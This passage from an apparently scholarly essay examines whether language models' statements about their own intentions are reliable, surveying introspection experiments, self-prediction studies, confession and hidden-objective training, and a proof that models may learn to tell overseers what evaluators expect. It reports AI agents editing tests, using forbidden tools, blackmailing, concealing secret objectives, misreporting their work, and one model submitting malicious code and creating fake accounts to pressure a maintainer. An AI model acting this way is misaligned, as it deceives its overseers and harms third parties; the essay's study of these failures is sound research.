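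Wang and colleagues did not examine activations, so their results are compatible with the model detecting an earlier intention but don't support it. Someone who knew Claude's style well could have given many of the same answers. Still, the results give anyone supervising an agent a reason for caution. If the agent edits a test, the repair fails, and the agent then says the edit wasn't its own, it may be basing that claim on the failure.

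### Four criteria and an injected thought

Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective awareness. The description must be accurate and grounded. The state must also influence the description internally, rather than through text the model has already written. A model that notices its own strange replies and concludes that someone has manipulated it fails this condition. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state before or while it reports the state. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it may not have recognised anything about itself until it produced the word.

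Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly that any model meets the last condition, and reports of intention probably don't need to meet it. On Bar-On's view, a man who says "I intend to resign" expresses the intention without first noticing it. Lindsey's condition excludes such direct expression, but functionalists can allow it because they require only that the intention cause the report.

In Lindsey's best-known experiment, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. He then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. An answer counts as a success only if the model reports the injection before it names the concept. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the released models reported one in 100 trials. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1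 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it seemed to notice the injection in just 2 of 50 trials.

These rates make a yes far more informative than a no. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. Starting from even odds, a yes would raise the chance of an injection to at least 87 per cent, while a no would lower it only to about 44 per cent if we count every failure as a denial. If models reported their intentions in the same way, we should take an admission such as "I was going to edit the tests" seriously and give very little weight to a denial.

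For the functionalist, the experiment shows that an internal state can cause a report about itself without passing through the text. But Lindsey introduced the state artificially, and the model usually failed to detect it.

### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen detected injections up to 54 per cent of the time and Llama up to 32 per cent, depending on the layer. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer.

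The models' wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, and that they name the right concept because the injection also makes them inclined to talk about it. In another test, putting the concept word into the conversation beforehand improved the models' naming more than their detection at every layer.

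Some of the yes answers are also suspect. At one layer where Qwen did well, injections also led it to say yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still said yes more often to the real question, so Lederman and Mahowald think it genuinely detects some injections at such layers.

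Detection without content would be almost useless for reports of intention. A man who knew only that he intended something couldn't tell his colleague whether to find a replacement. But detection without content can't explain the inserted-word result. A model that accepts "bread" when the injected concept was bread, but still apologises when it was something else, has to be sensitive to what the concept was.

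A model's reports can also reveal less than its activations do. In trials where the two open models denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, but the later layers suppressed this preference. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) similarly found in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* that small models gave nearly the same number whenever they rated their own emotive states, although the probabilities they assigned to the possible numbers changed with those states. So a failed report doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, but the person in charge usually has only the report.

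### Passing the test from the prompt alone

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the injection experiment shows a model detecting changes to its activations in particular. They added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. When Llama-3.1-70B could answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", it classed some of these trials as injections too. When they added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama's performance fell close to chance and it chose "injected thought" disproportionately often. Gemma 3 27B couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart either, so both models may just have been noticing that something was odd.

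Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test by Li Ji-An and others in which success seems to require a model to read its own activations. Researchers sort sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" into two groups according to the model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. In one version of the test, a simple classifier did about as well as the model using only the numbers that represent the input words before the network processes them. In another version, the researchers scrambled the labels so that they were unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell nearly to what it would have achieved by always guessing the more common label.

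This matters for any test of reports about intention. If a user writes "Please don't touch the tests", an agent can infer from the request that it intends to leave them alone, and anyone else who reads the request can infer the same. The inserted-word experiment at least meets Šekrst's demand that researchers change the internal state without changing the prompt.

Singh and colleagues also raise an objection that better controls wouldn't remove. They reserve "introspection" for a separate process that monitors the system's other processes, like Armstrong's scanner, and they argue that behaviour alone can't show that a model has one. A model that labels a film review negative is also using its activations, and nobody calls that introspection. They seem right about scanners, but a functionalist requires only that the intention regularly causes the report and that other things seldom do. The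 trials with the manipulated prompt are a bigger problem for the functionalist, because something else did cause the report in those trials.

### Predicting one's own answers

A model might know what it would do without detecting any state it is already in. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models how they would answer hypothetical prompts. For example, a model that would continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo" should say that the second letter of its answer would be "o". Models were also asked whether they would choose the option that made more money. They had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

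At first the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. After training on examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33 to 49 per cent on kinds of task it hadn't trained on. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama 3.1 70B that Llama had been trained on. Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too, although nobody had told it about the new behaviour. The models were bad at predicting features of long answers, such as stories.

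Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, came to the opposite conclusion after testing 21 open models that had no special training. They measured which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability, then asked it which was better English. If the model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than they matched those of a near-twin, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point, but they didn't. Tests on predicting the next word gave the same result.

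Both results may be correct, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. Song and colleagues also point out that Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, which alone might make GPT-4o bad at predicting Llama. The next step is to repeat Binder's experiment with a near-twin of Llama as the outside predictor. If the twin predicted Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, similarity would explain Llama's advantage over GPT-4o without any special access.

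Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out internally what it would answer and then read off the property it was asked about. This resembles the method Moran describes, in which a man finds out whether he intends to resign by considering whether to resign. Such a process would help the functionalist because it would produce both the report and the action. But predicting one's answer isn't the same as intending it. A model that is going to write "Togo" can predict that the second letter will be "o" without intending it to be, much as the marathon runner predicts that her shoes will wear down.

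### Judging by one's own writing

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a report as introspective if it is accurate and was caused in part by the state it describes. Their example is the temperature setting that Zakharova discusses. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a setting of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and correctly answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and correctly answered "high". The model wasn't always right, and Comșa and Shanahan didn't measure how often it was right.

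They contrast this with a poem about elephants by a later Gemini model, which said it had read the poem aloud several times while revising it. The model can't read aloud, so it was probably imitating what human poets say about their work.

The temperature does affect the report, but only through the elephant sentence, so the report fails Lindsey's condition that the influence be internal. It would also fail a stricter definition, which Lindsey attributes to Song and others, that requires introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with equally little computation. Anyone who reads about the stampeding hordes can tell that the temperature was high. Ryle would have been content with this sort of self-knowledge, but an agent with only this sort would know no more about its intentions than anyone who had read the transcript.

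### Why none of this settles Wright's account

If later models passed all these tests, and researchers could trace each report of an intention to a state that also guides what the model does, this still wouldn't refute Wright. As Holton argued, people can detect their intentions even if their judgements help to settle what counts as an intention.

Consistent failure wouldn't refute him either, because he never thought that people know their intentions by detecting them. The experiments check the model's answers against an activation the researchers chose, and so treat the intention and the judgement as separate facts. He could object to this, as he would to the calculation with Bayes' theorem.

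The question in the inserted-word experiment is also about the past, whereas Wright's provisional equation connects what a speaker intends now with what the speaker judges now. When Claude considers whether it meant to say "bread", the word is already there, and Claude's judgement can't change who put it there.

Wright's account requires that a model's sentences express judgements, and the experiments bear on whether they do. Lindsey's result is modest evidence that they can, because Claude's answer depended on more than the wording of the question.

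A better test of Wright's view would start from an unsettled choice. Researchers could look for an open-ended request for which the model's activations don't favour any particular food, ask the model which food it will write about, and see whether it keeps to its answer. If it answers "pizza" and then writes about pizza, its judgement may have settled what it intended. A functionalist would reply that giving the answer caused a new state, which then guided the writing. The experiment couldn't show which explanation was right.

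## Experiments comparing what models say they will do with what they do

Someone who runs an agent on thousands of tasks may not care whether its statements settle its intentions or only report them, as long as it does what it says. Researchers can test this by asking a model what it would do and measuring how well its answers match its behavior. The results are hard to interpret because a model can predict its own behavior correctly just by knowing what AI assistants usually do. It can also predict wrongly without having misreported any intention.

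### Asking models how often they would give in

For *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested twelve model entries from six labs on nine evaluations. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each count as two entries because they were tested with and without reasoning.

One evaluation tests how well a model predicts its own sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model answers multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and a user then insists that a different option is correct. For each subject, the researchers record the share of its correct answers that the model abandons. Separately, they describe the situation to the model and ask how many times out of 100 it would change its answer in that subject. The score is the correlation across subjects between the predicted and measured rates. A model that correctly predicts it will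 give in more often on law than on algebra can therefore score well even if both estimates are too low.

The other evaluations work the same way. Some measure whether models treat applicants for loans or parole differently according to age, sex and race, choose a wrong exam answer because it carries more points, or say things they don't believe when a prompt pressures them to. Others give the model tools and record whether it uses a forbidden one, breaks an airline's booking rules for an insistent customer, transfers that customer to a human, or resorts to acts such as blackmail. One measures how many exam questions the model gets right.

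Models' direct reports about themselves had almost no correlation with their conduct (+0.04). Llama 3.3 70B, for example, said it would never give in to the user on any subject. Random variation in the answers doesn't explain the result, because models gave much the same answers when asked again.

Giving the models more information helped, but it helped other predictors at least as much:

| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation with the model's conduct |
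|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | +0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| The model about itself, with its own record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| An outside model with the same record | +0.28 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, with the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the exact test items | +0.35 |
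| Other models' average conduct, with no questions asked | +0.53 |

The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance. But if the models had self-specific knowledge, meaning knowledge of what distinguishes them from other AI assistants, their answers should have got worse when the question no longer referred to the model itself, and they didn't. The +0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out individual errors. A fairer comparison is how well each model's own answers fit its conduct and that of other models. They fitted its own conduct at +0.27 and other models' conduct at +0.25.

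These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing self-specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's conduct the other models don't share:

self-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given the measurement noise. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be about 56 per cent. The actual estimates ranged from about 4 per cent for exam accuracy, where the same subjects are hard for different models, to about 97 per cent for breaking the airline's rules.

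The models' failure to show self-specific knowledge of their exam results is therefore unsurprising. Their failure on the airline's rules looks more serious, but that test had only seven conditions to correlate. Even a model given the exact items saw only the start of each conversation. It had to predict a long exchange with a persistent customer, which would be hard even for a model with accurate self-knowledge.

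### Flattery, size and training

Models did give themselves more favorable rates than they gave AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate for agents in general, or 9 points below it when they had seen the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they put their own rate higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it doesn't test a prediction they had made beforehand.

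Models' predictions about themselves were sometimes more accurate than their less flattering predictions about agents in general. On the exam that offers extra points for wrong answers, models underestimated their own rate of taking the points by only 2 percentage points on average, but overestimated the rate for agents in general by 31. On the forbidden-tool test, however, they underestimated their own rate by 42 percentage points. Explaining more fully what the researchers were measuring could make predictions less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would take the extra points 75 per cent of the time, but its prediction fell to zero when the question spelled out that this meant choosing an answer it believed was wrong.

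Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, self-reports from the frontier models scored 0.02 higher than those from the smaller ones, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Where the frontier models did improve, it was at predicting AI assistants in general, since their answers fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

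Binder and colleagues had taught models to predict features of their own replies, so Blandfort and Pawar tried something similar with how often models behave in a given way. They measured how much more likely each of four models was to endorse a behaviour when endorsing it meant answering "yes" rather than "no". They then trained each model on records of its own answers and tested it on types of question left out of the training. Before training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions of this tendency had a correlation of 0.76 with its actual conduct. The training changed the tendency it taught the model to predict, so the model's new predictions correlated more closely with its conduct before training (0.95) than with its conduct afterwards (0.85).

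The gains were also mostly limited to tasks close to the ones the models had practised. Training on single prompts raised Llama's accuracy about its own next reply from 46 to 74 per cent, but the score for its reports of how often it behaves in certain ways rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that while a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about its coming reply, whereas no single pass through the network represents how often it does something across hundreds of situations. They haven't tested this. If they are right, a model could be very bad at predicting its habits and still have access to what it is about to do.

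Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), where models described tendencies they had been trained to have. Both findings can be true, since a model may more easily describe a tendency that researchers have just trained into it than the many it acquired earlier. It would also help to know whether such a model says the same about AI agents in general. If training a model to flatter people led it to say that all AI agents flatter people, its description of itself would be correct but not specific to itself.

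### What a predicted rate has to do with an intention

A model asked "In how many situations out of 100 would you change your answer?" has to forecast its behavior, while a model that says "I intend to leave the tests unmodified" is making a statement about its present state of mind. Low scores on forecasting questions show that models are bad at predicting their own conduct. They count against a model's authority over its intentions only if we also assume that a speaker who can reliably say what it intends can also reliably say how often it acts in a given way.

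For people, the premise is false as a general rule. A man may know every evening whether he intends to pour a second glass of wine and still badly misjudge how many evenings a year he has one, because he decides each time on the spot and has never kept count. His wife could make a better estimate from the empty bottles she recycles, but his bad estimate gives her no reason to doubt him when he says he is going to open another bottle.

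An agent can say more reliably how often it will do something when a standing intention fixes the rate. Someone who intends never to drink before driving can answer "zero" without counting anything, and if he then does it every other week, we should doubt that he had that intention. So it matters which kind of conduct an evaluation measures. Nobody intends to get exactly fourteen out of twenty chemistry questions right, and a model can treat applicants unequally without intending to. But an agent could well have a policy against using a forbidden tool or blackmailing someone.

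Some evidence suggests that models answer questions about themselves by stating policies. Blandfort and Pawar compared two versions of their questions that differed only in whether the last sentence asked about "you" or about AI agents in general. In the six smaller models, 72 per cent of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent of the answers about AI agents. Where the answers differed most, a model would explain its answer about itself with "I would not", but would explain its answer about AI assistants by estimating how often their training leads them to defer to a confident user.

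If "I would not" states a policy, the forbidden-tool test seems to count against the models' reports. Every model in the study said it would never use the tool, but the models that Blandfort and Pawar could score used it about 42 per cent of the time on average. However, the test puts agents under increasing pressure, and the score alone can't rule out that an agent started with the policy and then abandoned it, as a man might change his mind about resigning.

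A better answer is that the model said "I would not" in one session and acted in others. Its statement wasn't in the context when the tool became available, so it couldn't guide what the model did. When the model said what it would do in those other sessions, it was a little like a man vouching for his brothers. He may know them well, but he has no first-person authority over what they intend.

The scoring method also excludes some true statements. GPT-5.5 never used the forbidden tool on the final test, so its denial was correct, but Blandfort and Pawar had to leave it out because a rate that is always zero can't correlate with anything. Models that did use the tool had made the same denial, so hearing it didn't help anyone predict whether a model would use the tool.

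If the answers about "you" contain something that the general answers lack, a model that rates itself worse in some situation than it rates AI agents in general should also behave worse there than other models do. Blandfort and Pawar tested this in four comparisons and found no reliable relation in any of them.

So the premise fails for most of the nine evaluations. Where it is plausible, the results are a good reason not to rely on sweeping assurances such as "I would never". They provide much less evidence about an agent that states at the start of a task what it will do in it, because no evaluation in the study had the agent make such a statement and then do the task.

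### Stated intentions that stay in the context

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, came closer to doing so. They gave 11 models questionnaires based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, the theory behind most research on people's stated intentions. The questions named a particular action in a particular setting. For instance, before a gambling task with cards, a model rated how far it agreed that it intended to turn cards over carefully. Three other tasks tested whether models gave in to social pressure, how they rated their confidence in their answers, and whether they sorted words along stereotyped lines.

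The researchers did not tell the models to be consistent, or mention during the questionnaire that a task would follow. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and wordings, and checked whether the same model acted differently when it had answered differently.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behavior at 0.40 across the card, social-pressure and confidence tasks, not far below the average of 0.47 for people. Answers to questions about broad personality traits, such as how cautious the model was in general, did not predict behavior.

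On the word-sorting task the correlation was −0.59, so models that more strongly said they intended to avoid bias tended to sort with more bias. The models could still have known their own intentions. A person can sincerely intend to have no stereotyped reactions and have them anyway, because such reactions are only partly under anyone's control.

Kocielnik and colleagues then moved the task into a new conversation, with the same settings but no record of the questionnaire. The correlation between stated intention and conduct fell from +0.47 to −0.07 for social pressure and from +0.22 to +0.12 for the card game. Averaged over the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clear positive relation. The correlation on the confidence task mostly remained, falling from +0.67 to +0.53, but the questions used for that correlation measured the models' attitude towards the behaviour,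 not their intentions.

In the tests of social pressure, what a model said it would do was fairly similar in the two set-ups (a correlation of +0.59), but how far it gave in under one was unrelated to how far it gave in under the other. The questionnaire had apparently been influencing the models' behaviour while it stayed in the conversation.

An intention is supposed to guide later conduct, and a model's stated intention may do this as a human's does, but only until the conversation ends. However, the questionnaire came in two versions that described opposite policies, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had to evaluate. The wording of the questions could therefore have produced both the answers and the conduct, without the answers affecting the conduct. Researchers could test this by keeping the questions and replacing the model's answers with the opposite ones. If the conduct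 then matches the new answers, what the model says about its intentions affects what it does, apart from any effect of the questions.

The collapse across conversations doesn't show that the original statements were false, since a model's intention may last only as long as the session in which it states it. The collapse matters less when an agent states its plan and carries out the whole task in one session than when a company questions a model before release and relies on the answers when it runs the model afterwards. Giving the model a persona doesn't solve the company's problem. When Kocielnik and colleagues assigned models detailed personas, the models usually described themselves more consistently from one conversation to the next, but none of the nine whose statements had stopped matching their behaviour began to match it again.

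### Choices that come before the announcement

Even within one session, a model may state an intention too late for it to guide the choice it describes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before each step, the model wrote out its reasoning and then chose one of four directions. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and made the model choose immediately, to see which direction it favored at each point.

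The preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers identified a sentence in which the model explicitly committed to a direction. In all but one of these, the preference had settled before that sentence, usually hundreds of tokens earlier.

On Paul's account, a person commits himself by thinking such a sentence. In this model, the sentence seems to announce a choice already in place, as a functionalist would expect of a report of an intention. But the model may have had only a leaning, which isn't yet an intention. A man pressed for an answer while he is still deliberating can usually give one, and he may go on deliberating afterwards without ever changing it. Even if the sentence of commitment has little effect on the choice, the reasoning written before it may have a large one. When the researchers transplanted reasoning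 from one decision into another, the model's choice followed the transplanted text.

Okcu and colleagues also measured how far each step fell short of what the model's own information recommended. They used its activations to estimate how likely it took each position in the grid to be, and its past choices to estimate how much it valued each position. They define the belief–action gap as

R = (expected value of the best available move) − (expected value of the move it made)

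with both values calculated from the model's estimated beliefs. If going up had an expected value of 0.8 and the model went left, for an expected value of 0.3, the gap would be 0.5. On average, the gap was 0.47 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.27 when it reasoned first. Some of this may come from misjudging what the model valued, because the estimated values predicted only 45 per cent of its moves even after reasoning, when guessing would get 25 per cent.

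A few cases can be interpreted without estimates. In three of them, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that this can happen but not how often.

A model's answers and actions can also conflict when much more is at stake. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of the situation, in which the model often attacked even in scenarios where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real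 people. That answer was a judgement about harm, not an avowal of an intention, so the attacks didn't make it false, but anyone who inferred from it that the model would hold back would often have been wrong.

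## Training a model so that its reports and its conduct agree

Developers can try to reduce these mismatches by training either the agent's reports or its conduct. Suppose an agent keeps writing that it intends to leave the tests unmodified and then edits them. Its developers could train it to report more accurately, for example by writing "If I can't repair the program, I'll probably edit the tests." This would make its reports better evidence of what it will do. In Anscombe's terms, this approach treats the mismatch as a mistake in what the agent said. The developers could instead train the agent to leave the tests alone, which treats the mismatch as a mistake in what it did and makes its stated intentions more like human commitments.

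### Making the model a better witness

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) contains an early proposal for training models to report on themselves accurately. Perez and Long wanted to learn whether AI systems have desires or conscious experiences, but thought models' own statements were poor evidence because models imitate human writing and say what raters reward. They suggested training a model on questions about itself whose answers researchers can check, such as whether it could perform a given task. If the model then accurately answered kinds of questions left out of its training, researchers would have some reason to trust its answers to questions that nobody can check. Perez and Long were not confident that this would work.

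OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a narrower method. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, it is asked to list the instructions it should have followed and say whether it followed each one. In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" even though the counts were wrong, then admitted this in its confession. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting that it cheated does not lower the model's reward.

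In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4 per cent of the time. OpenAI's definition suggests this is a share of all answers, not just of those that broke instructions. If so, a model that broke its instructions in a fifth of its answers would have failed to confess 22 per cent of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confusion rather than deceit.

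A confession describes an answer that is already in the context. The model could write an accurate one by rereading its answer and comparing it with the instructions, as any careful reader could. It can't use this method to check a statement about what it will do.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, came closer to intention by training a model to admit hidden objectives. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answers a school-level question, falsely in half the cases, and then says honestly whether the answer was true. They then gave it long tasks with a secret objective in its instructions and an order not to reveal it. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, which was far more expensive.

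When Li and colleagues asked the original GPT-4.1 whether it had a secret objective, it denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted its secret objective, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't. Training raised its F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives admitted with the share of admissions that are true, from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

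It is impressive that a habit learned from quiz questions spread this far. But the secret objective was in the prompt, and the model admitted to having it whether or not it had carried it out, so the model may have been reporting its instructions rather than an intention. The training also made the model less likely to follow a developer's instruction over a user's conflicting request (61 per cent of the time, down from 72), which may have helped it disregard the order to keep quiet. It pursued the secret objectives as successfully as it had before the training.

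Li and colleagues also had the trained model answer questions about work done by the original GPT-4.1. It did worse than when answering about its own work, but still far better than GPT-4.1 did when answering about its own. Much of what the trained model learned therefore seems to be a readiness to read a record and report it frankly, whether or not the record is its own.

Objectives that a model acquires in training are harder to report, because they aren't written in the context. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each of hundreds of copies of a model a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make every copy describe its own habit. They tested the adapter on the 56 models in AuditBench, an existing benchmark whose makers had trained the models to misbehave and to deny it. An investigating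 agent with access to the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent with the next best tool.

The adapter also makes models report habits they don't have, often ones from the adapter's own training. In another test, a model had dozens of bad habits that all served one hidden goal, to score well with the automatic grader used in training. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 habits, up from 2 without it, but it never mentioned the goal. For anyone interested in intentions, that omission is the most serious failure, because knowing the goal would help predict what the model will do in a new situation.

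Training a model to report on itself can also change what it reports on. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models trained on their own records began to behave differently. Perez and Long foresaw a stronger effect, in which training may create the preference a model reports. If developers reward a model both for saying that it has a certain preference and for being truthful, only a model that really has the preference can satisfy both demands. The model's reports would then be poor evidence of what it was like before the training. But the effect could help the person in charge of an agent, since rewarding "I intend to leave the tests unmodified" together with truthfulness might produce an agent that does intend to.

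### Making the model keep its word

*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when the traits it declares describe how it behaves. Such a reward leaves open whether the declarations or the behaviour should change. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tried both. They had Llama-3.1-8B state rules for handling various kinds of request, such as requests for hate speech, and separately answer requests of those kinds. A panel of AI judges scored how well the answers complied with the rules. The training objective was

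λ × (objective for the answers) + (1 − λ) × (objective for the rules),

so that λ = 0 changed the rules, λ = 1 changed the answers, and λ = 0.5 changed both.

Google's Gemini then wrote requests that the model should refuse if its rules were accurate. In a second test, Gemini predicted the model's replies to 400 borderline requests, with and without reading the rules. A third test measured how often the model complied with harmful requests.

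| | Before training | Rules trained | Both trained | Answers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when its rules implied that it would | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Change in Gemini's errors after reading the rules | +9% | −81% | −66% | +29% |
| Complied with harmful requests | 15% | under 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Training the rules made the model much better at describing its own conduct. Training the answers made it much safer, but also raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 10 per cent. After the answer training, Gemini's predictions were less accurate when it was given the model's rules. A comparison model, rewarded for good answers without reference to its rules, scored slightly above 62 per cent on the first test. Training the answers therefore improved the model's conduct, but did not clearly increase the influence of its stated rules on that conduct.

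Agreement between words and conduct can also be worthless. A model that says it refuses everything, and does, is consistent but useless. In early attempts, models often settled on one rule for every situation, "be safe", which is too vague to predict anything. Pres and colleagues needed extra rewards and more structured questions to prevent this. A stated plan is similarly useful only if it excludes something the agent might otherwise do. An agent rewarded for keeping to its announced plans might learn to announce "I'll do my best to fix the program", which is compatible with editing the tests.

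With those safeguards, the model's answers and rules also agreed better on two kinds of request not included in the training. Larger companies train their models' conduct on much longer statements of principle. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have plays a crucial role in training. In a related method, Open Character Training, developers write the principles in the first person. *Constitutional AI Alignment* quotes one: "I prioritize the good of humanity over my own interests."

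Some of this training carries over to new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents discussing their principles before the usual training on good answers. Two models given identical training on answers could then end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents discussed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about a well-behaved AI cut harmful conduct in tests of agents by more than a factor of three, although the documents were unrelated to the tests. But in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) still found leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in high-stakes tests.

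The details of post-training make a large difference to whether a model's words and conduct agree. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) asked models which action was right for a character, then put them in the character's place. In one scenario, a hospital clerk will keep her job if she reports an average waiting time below thirty minutes, but the true figure is thirty-eight. OLMo-3 judged that she should report the true figure, but when placed in her role, it entered twenty-nine in 20 of 32 runs. Meta's own version of Llama-3.1 and the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 started from the same pretrained weights, yet Meta's model acted against its own judgement under pressure, while Tulu 3 showed no detectable tendency to do so. The study tested judgements about what is right, not statements of intention, but its results suggest that a gap between words and conduct isn't a fixed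 property of language models.

Keeping to a principle is still different from keeping to a particular plan. *From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples from repeated games in which two models can cooperate or exploit each other. Gemini announced that it would cooperate in the next round and did. Claude proposed cooperating and then exploited an opponent that had cooperated. The examples don't show how often models propose cooperating and then exploit their opponents, but a model with admirable principles could do this too.

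### Models that have learned what to say

Suppose a model aims to mislead its developers. If they reward confessions, it will confess to small things, which will make its denials of large ones more believable. If they reward it for saying that it intends to leave the tests alone, it will say so, just as an honest model would. Šekrst's point about trained denials of consciousness applies here too, since rewarding a model for saying something can lead it to say it whether or not it is true.

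*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this worry. It defines an honest answer as the one the agent itself considers most probable. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer its evaluator would consider most probable. If the evaluator is always right during training, a capable honest agent and a capable evaluation simulator give the same answers and earn the same reward. Their answers differ only where the evaluator would be wrong.

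For example, suppose that during training the developers can see every file the agent might edit. Both kinds of agent learn to say "I intend to edit the tests" whenever they are going to do so. Later, each agent decides to fake the test results in a way the developers wouldn't notice. The honest agent says so, but the simulator says it will leave the tests alone, because that is what the developers would conclude.

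Friedl and colleagues prove that if training depends only on behaviour, and doesn't favour one fully capable agent over another, it may produce the simulator even when the feedback is perfect. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will be a simulator. Their proofs concern facts about the agent's surroundings that developers can't observe, but the same reasoning seems to apply to an agent's intentions, which developers can't observe directly either.

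The theorem about perfect feedback shows what may happen but not how likely it is, and two experiments suggest that real training often goes better. In one, OpenAI trained a model with a weak judge, which the model learned to fool with its answers. Its confessions nevertheless became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that holds up when checked.

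Li and colleagues tried their method with questions so hard that GPT-4.1 consistently got them wrong. When they trained the model to say which answers were true, it mostly stopped admitting to secret objectives, but when they trained it to say which answers it believed, it admitted to them much more often. If it had only been learning to say what a grader would mark as correct, training it on the true answers should have worked at least as well.

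This is encouraging evidence about present models. But OpenAI's explanation depends on lying being difficult, and lying should become easier as models become more capable.

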